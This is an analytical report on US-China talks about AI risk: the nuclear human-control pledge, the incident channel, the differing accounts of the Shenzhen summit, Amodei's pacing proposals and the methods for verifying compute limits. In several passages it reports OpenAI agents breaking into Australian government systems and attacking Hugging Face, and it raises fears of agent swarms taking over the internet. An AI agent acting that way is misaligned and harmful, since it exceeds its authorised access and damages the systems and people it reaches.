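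The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and what the government should do about them. It will consider whether laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass their models' safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. It will also examine the consequences of excessive regulation. Democratic Representative Lori Trahan complained that the Force had no lasting strategy backed by Congress.

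Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", so he accepts at least part of the case for racing. His task force brings together intelligence and defence officials whom a Manhattan Project for AGI would need. But it has no laboratory, chips or authority to merge companies, and Congress would probably have to provide all three.

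## What have the United States and China agreed on AI?

The United States and China have agreed that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. They have also agreed to hold talks on the risks of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. Neither has promised to develop AI more slowly. American officials say the two presidents agreed on more than this in Shenzhen in November 2026, but the published Chinese accounts are vaguer.

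The two governments usually issue separate statements about the same meeting, so it helps to compare them. A commitment that both describe in similar words is probably real. If only one government mentions a commitment, the other may have understood it differently or may not want to be held to it.

### Woodside and Geneva

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023. The White House said they had affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI through government talks. China's foreign ministry also announced talks on AI, but listed them among several kinds of cooperation and put less emphasis on the risks. According to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting a "red phone" for AI emergencies.

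American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. The Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI. The Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry and wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* reports, citing four people who attended, that the Americans arrived with high hopes but the Chinese delegation dismissed their fears of runaway AI as academic. Chinese officials may have suspected that the United States, which was trying to deny them chips, was looking for another reason to hold them back.

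The choice of delegates may also have been a problem. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites the stalled Geneva meeting as a reason to send senior officials with real technical experts. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a report from Sandia, an American national laboratory, describes the results of the talks that began at Woodside as modest.

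### The nuclear agreement in Lima

Biden and Xi met again in November 2024, in Lima, two months before Biden left office. They affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments reported this in nearly the same words. They also said that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly, but that statement is too vague to forbid anything in particular.

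The nuclear commitment is clearer, but it covers only the decision to use the weapons. Both countries could keep it and still use AI to detect an attack, interpret sensor data, plan a response, and transmit orders.

That matters because a leader's decision depends heavily on what the rest of the system reports. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and told his superiors so. If software had done his job, it might have passed the alarm on with a recommendation to retaliate. A leader with ten minutes to respond would still have made the decision, but with little basis for rejecting the advice.

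The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. It wants the United States and China to consider AI's possible benefits and identify red lines both can accept. For example, they might let AI check sensor data for errors but forbid it to recommend a launch.

The Lima agreement also does not cover conventional weapons. Automated drones or cyber defences could still start a "flash war", and humans might control the decision to use nuclear weapons only after a war had begun. The agreement gives neither side a way to check that the other is complying. A country could hardly let its rival inspect its nuclear command software without exposing weaknesses.

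Both governments could accept the Lima agreement because it required them to give up very little. The United States, Britain and France had already made the same commitment in 2022. China has long promised not to use nuclear weapons first, so it has less need to decide very quickly than a country that might use them first. The Communist Party also insists on commanding the army itself, and would probably be reluctant to let a machine make its most important military decision.

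The agreement also did not cover the size of China's nuclear arsenal, the subject China least wanted to discuss. The Pentagon estimated that China had about 600 warheads in 2024, while the United States had about 3,700. China was building more, and in July 2024 it had suspended arms-control talks because of American weapons sales to Taiwan.

Neither country gave up anything it wanted in this agreement, but the promise can still be useful. An officer in either country who opposes automating nuclear launches can now point out that the president has ruled it out. But the agreement is weak evidence that either country would accept a limit on something it wants to do.

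### Beijing, May 2026

The official talks then seem to have lapsed. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that at Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for them to resume. The next month, Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks from AI. The newsletter says that such experts do not speak for the government, although they influence the debate in China.

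Trump visited Beijing in May. On 19 May, the Chinese spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm exports and two new economic boards, but does not mention AI. Trump may have thought the trade deals made better news for him than talks about AI safety. The White House confirmed the dialogue in September, so China had probably not exaggerated.

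Misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals was an easier subject to start with than rivalry between the two countries. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) notes that both governments worry about it. MacCarthy and Schonander recommended in July that the talks stick to subjects such as misuse, cyber threats and unreliable AI systems. They wanted experts to exchange good practices without negotiating a deal, and they wanted the talks to leave out export controls, open-source models and Chinese access to American models. Their plan would avoid some of the arguments that spoiled the Geneva talks, but it would also exclude what Beijing most wants to discuss.

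### The September agreement

AI came up at trade talks in New York on 20 September, four days before Trump and Xi met at the White House. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American team and Vice-Premier He Lifeng the Chinese one. Trump did not want the talks to restrain AI. Before the summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China did too, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*.

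News India Times' *China and US must hold line of no conflict, no confrontation* (2026) quotes Xi as saying that competition should be "a race of catching up with one another", not a wrestling match with a winner and a loser. He also said that people must keep AI under control.

After the summit, the White House announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry also announced both. The governments also agreed to speed up work on communication between their armed forces in a crisis, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

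The two governments disagreed about what to call the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's new name for AI, but Beijing said only that it "respects the US side's wording". Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that on 28 September Guo was still calling the talks an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue". The name is unimportant, but the White House apparently mistook a polite reply for agreement, and it could do so again on a more important issue.

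### What should count as an incident?

Tsinghua CISS warns that either country could mistake a cyber incident involving AI for deliberate escalation. If the OpenAI agents that got into Australian government systems in the summer of 2026 had got into a Chinese ministry instead, Beijing might have assumed that the American government sent them. A quick explanation could have prevented retaliation, if Beijing believed it. But a government that had ordered an attack could also blame a runaway agent, so the explanation would need evidence.

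Neither government has announced the rules for using the channel. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at a consultancy, told VOA that one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

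If many of the more than 100 organisations that OpenAI warned about its agents had been Chinese, Triolo's threshold might have produced dozens of notifications, while Chan's might have produced none. A low threshold could make serious cases hard to spot among minor ones, but a high one would exclude near misses that might help both countries anticipate worse incidents.

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution also distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government would have little reason to report its own attack, though it might report one by criminals on its territory.

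The United States and the Soviet Union could define an incident more easily. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained event that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war. Such events are rare and clearly serious. AI agents break rules far more often, and it can take days to find out how much harm they have done.

### Who would be told, and how much?

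A government can't warn its rival about an incident it hasn't heard about. Triolo says both countries would first have to require their main AI companies to report serious incidents. They would also need technical staff to run the channel, perhaps at their existing AI safety institutes. Sisson thinks news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both presidents.

Even a strict reporting law would not guarantee a fast warning. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, but according to OpenAI's technical report, the company only discovered on 20 July that they were probably responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese power company, Beijing would have had a week to interpret the attack before OpenAI could explain it.

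An AI channel also depends on each side answering the other. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Triolo thinks an AI channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that its survival depends on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. A useful report might have to explain which flaw an agent exploited and what the model behind it can do. Those details could also help a rival exploit the flaw or copy the model, so each side will be tempted to share too little to be convincing.

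### What happened in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington announced new limits on renting chips to Chinese companies. Officials have since given different accounts of what the two leaders agreed on AI.

Bessent described the broadest commitment. He told CNBC the next day that people should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would go well beyond the Lima agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

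The two phrases Bessent used would have quite different effects. If an officer orders an assault and drones then choose their own targets, that might break a rule about any military decision, but not one about starting a major operation. "Involved" is also vague, since an officer who approves a list of 100 targets in a minute is involved in choosing them. Bessent gave no definitions and described no way of checking compliance.

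Trump seems to have announced only an intention to reach an agreement with Xi on AI guardrails. On 20 November, he told reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us", because "there really is no third place" (Chang, Ordoñez and Myre, *The latest from Trump's press conference*, 2026). *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (KJZZ, 2026) reports that he did not explain what the guardrails would be, when the countries would negotiate them or how they would apply.

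The Chinese account mostly covers what Xi wants. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), he called on both countries to communicate and coordinate more to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". He had said much the same in Washington. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) says China's foreign ministry recorded Trump as calling for cooperation on "super intelligence", but described no specific safety mechanism that the leaders had agreed on. Neither outlet reports Chinese confirmation of what Bessent said about military decisions. The White House had not yet published its account when Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* appeared.

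These accounts could all describe the same conversation. If Xi said that people must control AI and Trump agreed, Bessent might have taken this as a military commitment and Trump as a plan for guardrails. Or Xi may have accepted exactly what Bessent described, which would be a natural extension of the Lima agreement. But the confusion over "super intelligence" in September is a good reason not to treat an American official's report as a Chinese promise.

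### Trump's speech against global rules

On the day he met Xi, Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "globalist regulation" of AI. Interfax-Ukraine reports that he also opposed anything else that could control or restrain the technology, and said he would not allow it. He thought AI was almost entirely good, but admitted that it had some bad elements and needed careful handling.

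He may see no conflict between this and his joint guardrails. An international body could make rules that the United States disliked, whereas a deal with Xi would need Trump's consent. His remark that there is no third place suggests he thinks only two countries matter. But guardrails that did not restrain AI at all would be of little use, and in Shenzhen he seemed to rule out any restraint.

China wants other countries to have a larger role in governing AI. Guo said in September that the United Nations should be central to governing it, and according to EconoTimes, Xi called for shared rules and technical standards in July. The United States and China could therefore agree on a safeguard but still disagree about whether other countries should help write it.

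Some safeguards would need other countries to take part. Russia has about as many nuclear weapons as the United States, and the Lima agreement does not bind it. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also met in Shenzhen, but KJZZ reports that they agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks.

### Has the dialogue met?

Neither government appears to have announced a separate meeting of the AI dialogue by late November, and it is unclear what would count as one. The White House promised the "next" exchange by November, implying an earlier one, while Yeni Şafak described the November talks as the first. The Korea Times said the White House probably meant the meeting between Trump and Xi. If so, the two sides kept their promise, but the presidents discussed AI for only part of an hour that also covered trade and Taiwan.

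Trade officials have been quicker. The Board of Trade, which the presidents agreed to create in May, held its first meeting, by video, on 13 November, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic aim for the AI talks was to begin discussing how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Officials who understand the technology would need to discuss it at some length, but they would not need a treaty or much trust.

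Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. According to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, they were expected to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and the future of the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027. The report did not mention any planned agreement on AI. Trump could use the meeting to explain his guardrails, but the truce deadline, which matters to many more businesses, would also need the leaders' attention.

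### What have the talks changed?

None of the reported commitments limits how fast either country develops AI, how much compute its laboratories use or what their models can do, so people who want to race can accept all of them. Bessent, in the same interview where he described the military agreement, said that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

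Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks relations between the two countries may not allow much more than the September agreement. China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, so it has reason to reject limits that would preserve the American lead. The United States has reason to reject any that would erase it.

The talks could still make an accidental war less likely. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, and their leaders used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. The hotline did not stop the arms race, and the Soviet arsenal grew roughly tenfold by the mid-1980s, but making a race less dangerous is useful even if the race continues. The AI channel could do the same if the two sides agree on how to use it.

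Talking may also help if the two countries are in a trust dilemma, because each would need to know how seriously the other takes the danger of losing control of AI. In 2024, Chinese negotiators reportedly treated that danger as theoretical. By 2026, Xi was raising human control of AI at summits, and his government had agreed to a channel for incidents. This is a real change in what China says, though Xi might be more concerned about AI weakening the Party than about AI escaping its makers.

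## Could the two countries agree to slow down and check that both comply?

The United States and China could probably verify each other's compliance with limits on large data centres within a few years, if they started work on the necessary equipment soon. Neither can yet tell whether the other is using AI to speed up AI research, which is what many people at the leading laboratories most want to slow. No agreement between the two governments so far limits AI development, so they would have to negotiate a deal almost from scratch.

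### From a ban to a speed limit

The Future of Life Institute published the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Its signatories want a ban on building superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could do it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported it. The institute counts 134,015 signatures. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*, lists among the first signatories the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. Opposition to superintelligence crosses party lines. But the statement doesn't define superintelligence or name anyone who would enforce the ban, so a company could claim that its next model fell just short of superintelligence.

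In July 2026, employees of the leading laboratories asked for something much milder. Their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signers, including Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague, and suggested that the signers had the regulatory climate in mind, since export controls had recently forced Anthropic to suspend its newest models for several weeks. The letter committed neither OpenAI nor Anthropic to anything, and both companies endorsed it, according to thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being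 Able to Pace the Frontier*.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of its own staff. They check how it trains its models and whether it keeps its safety promises, and they report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
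- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, bearing in mind how hard it will be to verify them.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately. The third step has four levels, according to The New Indian Express. The lowest level is a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons, the third is a speed limit on AI's improvement of itself, and the highest is a full pause. Amodei does not want a full pause, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

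That second essay, from 30 November, proposes making the speed limit American law. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a highly capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait. Such a wait would slow a laboratory less than a halt of the same length, because its researchers could keep working with older models. Under another of Amodei's proposed rules, training or use of a model could be blocked if its abilities had outrun its safeguards.

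### Support and suspicion

Within two days of the September essay, the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind had endorsed it. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would admit embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk's support was more qualified. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new abilities from the public. That is a large reservation, because Amodei worries about what models do inside the laboratory as well as what customers do with them.

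Trump rejected the plan and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the regulation would instead bankrupt the leaders' smaller competitors. It also doubts that the evaluators would be independent. It reports that Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, and that METR, the research group Amodei suggests, gets some of its money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic.

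Karpf (2026) makes a better objection in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish banks that don't. Evaluators invited in by a company have no such power. In September, Amodei was offering inspection without penalties. His later proposal partly answers the objection, because it would make evaluators and testing compulsory.

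In a statement from the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called on AI companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. The sponsors did not say how the companies could do this lawfully.

### Can companies agree to slow down?

American competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree to produce less. If the leading laboratories jointly delayed their next models, customers could accuse them of forming a cartel, and the executives involved could in principle face prison. Amodei therefore wants an antitrust waiver. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. Hanley and Rao's suspicion is reasonable, since an exemption broad enough to cover the speed of research might also let companies coordinate on prices or keep out newcomers.

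AI companies can already do a good deal within antitrust law. A company may make a public promise by itself, and a rival may decide to match it, as Altman did with the evaluators. Companies can usually share methods for testing models, because this doesn't restrict what anyone sells. Something closer to a joint slowdown could use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power during the Covid pandemic to coordinate medical supplies.

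A law that applied to every frontier developer would avoid the competition law problem, since companies would be obeying the government rather than making agreements with each other. Competition law is therefore a serious obstacle to private deals, but not to a national limit or a treaty between the United States and China. Amodei calls regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective way to pace development.

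### Why does the plan also target China?

Amodei asks Washington to pursue safety agreements with Beijing and also to deny China chips, stop it from renting computing power abroad and crack down on distillation. He wants these controls because an agreement may fail, and they are meant to gain time even if China never agrees to anything. In a passage Bauschard quotes, he writes that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and that if those projects avoided the risks, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

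But the controls may do little to make China slow down. The New Indian Express bases this objection on the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which a laggard may race while the leader pauses. It argues that the laggard stops racing when it fears catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. Their equations support this. Suppose that losing is worth nothing to China, that China is almost certain to lose if it pauses, and that racing gives it a chance p of winning, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins. It gains p × (0.85 − 0.15C) by racing, where C is how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the value of a safe win. That gain is positive whenever C is below about 5.7. Taking away chips lowers p, which changes the size of the gain but not its sign.

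Evidence that AI is dangerous could raise C, but the essay has three paragraphs on chips and, by The New Indian Express' count, one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing. Amodei could fairly reply that he can't rely on changing China's mind. The controls are meant to lower p, which still protects the United States if persuasion fails.

The tone of Anthropic's CEO is harder to defend. Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, thinks it unrealistic to call China authoritarian and a grave danger and then expect it to negotiate. He suggests starting from what both countries stand to lose. The United States could do this without giving anything up, including its export controls.

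### What would an agreement limit?

A limit on training compute is the easiest to define. Negotiators could set a maximum number of operations for a training run, or a maximum number of chips for research. Large training runs need large data centres, which are hard to hide. But better methods let developers do more with the same chips. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a cap at a tenth of the dangerous amount would stop being safe after a little over three years. The countries would have to keep lowering the cap and agree on each reduction.

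A limit on automated AI research would deal more directly with the fear that AI will improve itself too fast for anyone to control, but it is also much harder to observe. SALT, the American–Soviet agreement Amodei takes as his model, limited missile launchers, which satellites could count. The New Indian Express points out that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks exactly the same from outside as one where an AI is answering questions about recipes. Evaluators embedded in the companies could tell the difference, but Beijing is unlikely to trust an American evaluator's report on an American company, or to let an American evaluator into DeepSeek.

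Limits on deployment are easy to check when a company offers its model to the public, because a foreign government can become a customer. They are close to useless for models that a laboratory or an army keeps to itself. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin School (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), rates rules for AI-enabled weapons as especially hard to verify, possible only to a very limited extent today and to a limited extent after five years of serious work. That is discouraging for the commitment on military decisions that Scott Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit, because checking whether a person or a program chose a target may require inspecting software that no army would show its rival.

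### How could each country check?

Harack and colleagues assume that developers can spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms may improve quickly, and that armies and spies will use AI for secret work that a treaty might still have to cover. A check has to show that a rival is following the rules without revealing what else the rival is doing. A method that works under these deliberately hard conditions should also work under easier ones.

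Each country can already gather **intelligence** on the other without its permission. Satellites can spot data centres, power stations and cooling equipment, and spies may learn about secret programmes. But Harack and colleagues think such methods reveal only in broad terms what a state is doing, such as how much it invests in compute or power. Satellite images can't show whether a data centre is running a search engine or training an AI weapon.

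**Chip accounting** means recording who has each advanced chip, starting from the factory. Only a few companies make these chips, so the two countries could count new ones fairly soon if both opened their sales records and factories. Older chips would be harder to account for because some were smuggled, and nobody has a full list of where those are. IFP estimated that smuggled chips provide about a fifth of China's compute. If China's leading laboratory also has about a fifth of the country's compute, the smuggled chips would be enough for a second laboratory of the same size.

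**Inspecting data centres** would let each side compare the other's declared chips with those on site. Inspectors could start as soon as both governments let them in, which neither has offered to do. They could easily count the chips but would struggle to tell what the chips had been computing the week before. They could visit only the sites they knew about, and a small cluster could be hard to find. A cluster of 750 Nvidia H100s, the limit in the American rule on renting, needs roughly a megawatt, about as much as a large office building. One such cluster couldn't train a frontier model by itself, but a hundred linked together would be more worrying.

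**Checking workloads** is the most ambitious method and the least ready. Harack and colleagues judge that compliance with rules on data-centre computation can't be verified today, but could be after five years of serious effort. Under one scheme, special hardware in data centres could keep a sealed record of the chips' work. A separate data centre that both countries had examined and trusted would later repeat a random sample of that work and report only whether it matched the record and obeyed the rules, so neither country would see the other's models.

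Even a small sample could catch a large violation. Suppose a forbidden training run consisted of 10,000 pieces of work, and the trusted data centre repeated one piece in every 2,000 at random. The chance that it repeated none of the 10,000 would be (1 − 1/2,000)^10,000, which is less than 1 per cent. But sampling cannot detect work done on chips outside the system, so it depends on chip accounting. Each country would also have to believe that the other had not hidden a back door in the hardware.

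**Whistleblowers** can reveal violations that technical monitoring can't detect. For example, an engineer might know that the official training run is a cover for another one. Staff at American companies already speak out fairly often, and an agreement could give inspectors the right to interview people. But a Chinese researcher who exposed a secret state project would be taking an enormous risk, so a lack of reports from China would be much weaker evidence of compliance than a lack of reports from American companies.

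A country that cheated would have to evade all of these checks at once, which would take unrecorded chips, a hidden building, a power supply that attracted no attention, and staff who kept quiet. Harack and colleagues therefore recommend combining imperfect methods. Even the combined checks may not have to be perfect, because in a trust dilemma a state that greatly fears a catastrophe can sensibly pause even if it has some doubts about its rival.

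Five years of serious work on workload checks, begun in July 2025, would have ended in 2030, but governments have shown little sign of starting. Amodei fears that within six to 12 months of his September essay, a swarm like OpenAI's could take over much of the internet. If he is right, the checks will come too late for the first dangerous systems, and an early agreement would have to rely on cruder methods.

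### Missiles and germs

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on weapons they could count. SALT froze the number of missile launchers in 1972, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. When the Soviet Union later built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk that broke a related treaty, American satellites found it, and the Soviet government eventually admitted the violation and dismantled the radar.

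The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 went further by requiring the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy a whole class of missiles and let each other inspect their sites. They destroyed 2,692 missiles. For 13 years, American inspectors watched the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Harack and colleagues use the treaty to argue that better verification can make new agreements possible, since neither government would have destroyed its missiles on the other's word.

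A cap on hardware can leave other ways to gain capability, though. SALT restricted launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, so the United States and the Soviet Union fitted more warheads to each one, and their warhead totals rose by thousands. A cap on chips could similarly encourage laboratories to focus on improving their algorithms.

Biological weapons were much harder to count. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned them but provided no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed bad meat. Western governments were suspicious but learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.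 Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

A whistleblower exposed the programme, but about 15 years late. A laboratory that grows germs for weapons can look like one that makes vaccines, and it can fit in an ordinary building. Frontier AI is more like missiles as long as it needs enormous data centres. It will become more like biological weapons if better algorithms let people build dangerous systems with far fewer chips.

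### What does the public want?

American polls show strong support for caution, but the results depend on the answers people can choose from. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll found that 64 per cent of Americans thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5 per cent favoured fast development without regulation. The institute wrote in its press release that Americans "Don't Want It", which is too strong, because the 64 per cent includes people who would accept superhuman AI once it was proven safe.

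The same year, Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed. This result is more informative because Gallup told respondents that keeping the rules could slow development, although it didn't mention who might get ahead.

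A 2024 poll of voters by the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, did mention China. Half wanted the United States to use its lead to enforce safety restrictions and strict testing, and so stop any country from building a powerful AI system. Another 23 per cent wanted it to build such a system as fast as possible, to outpace China and gain a decisive advantage. But the more popular option depended on America being able to restrain everyone else. None of the pollsters asked whether the United States should slow down if China refused to, which is the choice Amodei's critics say it would face. Politicians can cite plenty of support in the polls for safety rules and for seeking an agreement, but much less for unilateral restraint.

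### Would talks help China catch up?

Opponents of an agreement fear that China would use negotiations to catch up. Its laboratories could keep working while American ones held back to show good faith, and a treaty might then freeze both countries at the same level. This is easy to avoid, because nothing requires American laboratories to slow down during the talks. A greater risk is that China would demand chips in exchange for an agreement, and that the United States would provide them before any checks were in place.

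The treaty's effect on the American advantage in compute depends on how negotiators define the limit. If both countries halved the compute they use for research, the United States would keep the same proportional advantage, but a single absolute cap would eliminate it, so China would prefer the cap. Rivals have sometimes accepted unequal limits. In 1922, Japan agreed to three tons of large warships for every five that Britain or the United States had, but it came to resent the ratio and left the system in 1936.

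China also has reason to worry about cheating. If the United States broke a freeze, its lead would start to grow at once, whereas China would first have to close a gap of six or seven months, which would give American inspectors some time to notice. China might therefore need stricter checks than the United States does, although it is also the more secretive country.

Supporters of talks answer that the two countries could start with narrower agreements and build trust. In 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, which were much harder to detect from a distance. Those tests continued, but the treaty cut fallout, and agreements on the spread of nuclear weapons and on missiles followed within ten years. An AI agreement could similarly start with the largest data centres. The Toda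 Peace Institute would bring in the United Nations and use arms control experience to design checks that can work when rivals don't trust each other.

The Biological Weapons Convention is a reason for caution about this argument. It was also a partial agreement, and it led other countries to trust the Soviet Union when they shouldn't have. A narrow deal is a better foundation if each side can check whether the other complies, or if neither has much to gain by cheating. Both a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons and a speed limit on AI research would be very hard to check, but the two governments would be far less tempted to break the ban, because neither wants terrorists to have these weapons.

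The two governments could also develop the verification hardware together before deciding whether to agree to any limits. Each would have to let the other's engineers examine its designs, which both countries' security services would probably resist. But neither would have to give up compute or slow its laboratories, so the work wouldn't help China catch up.
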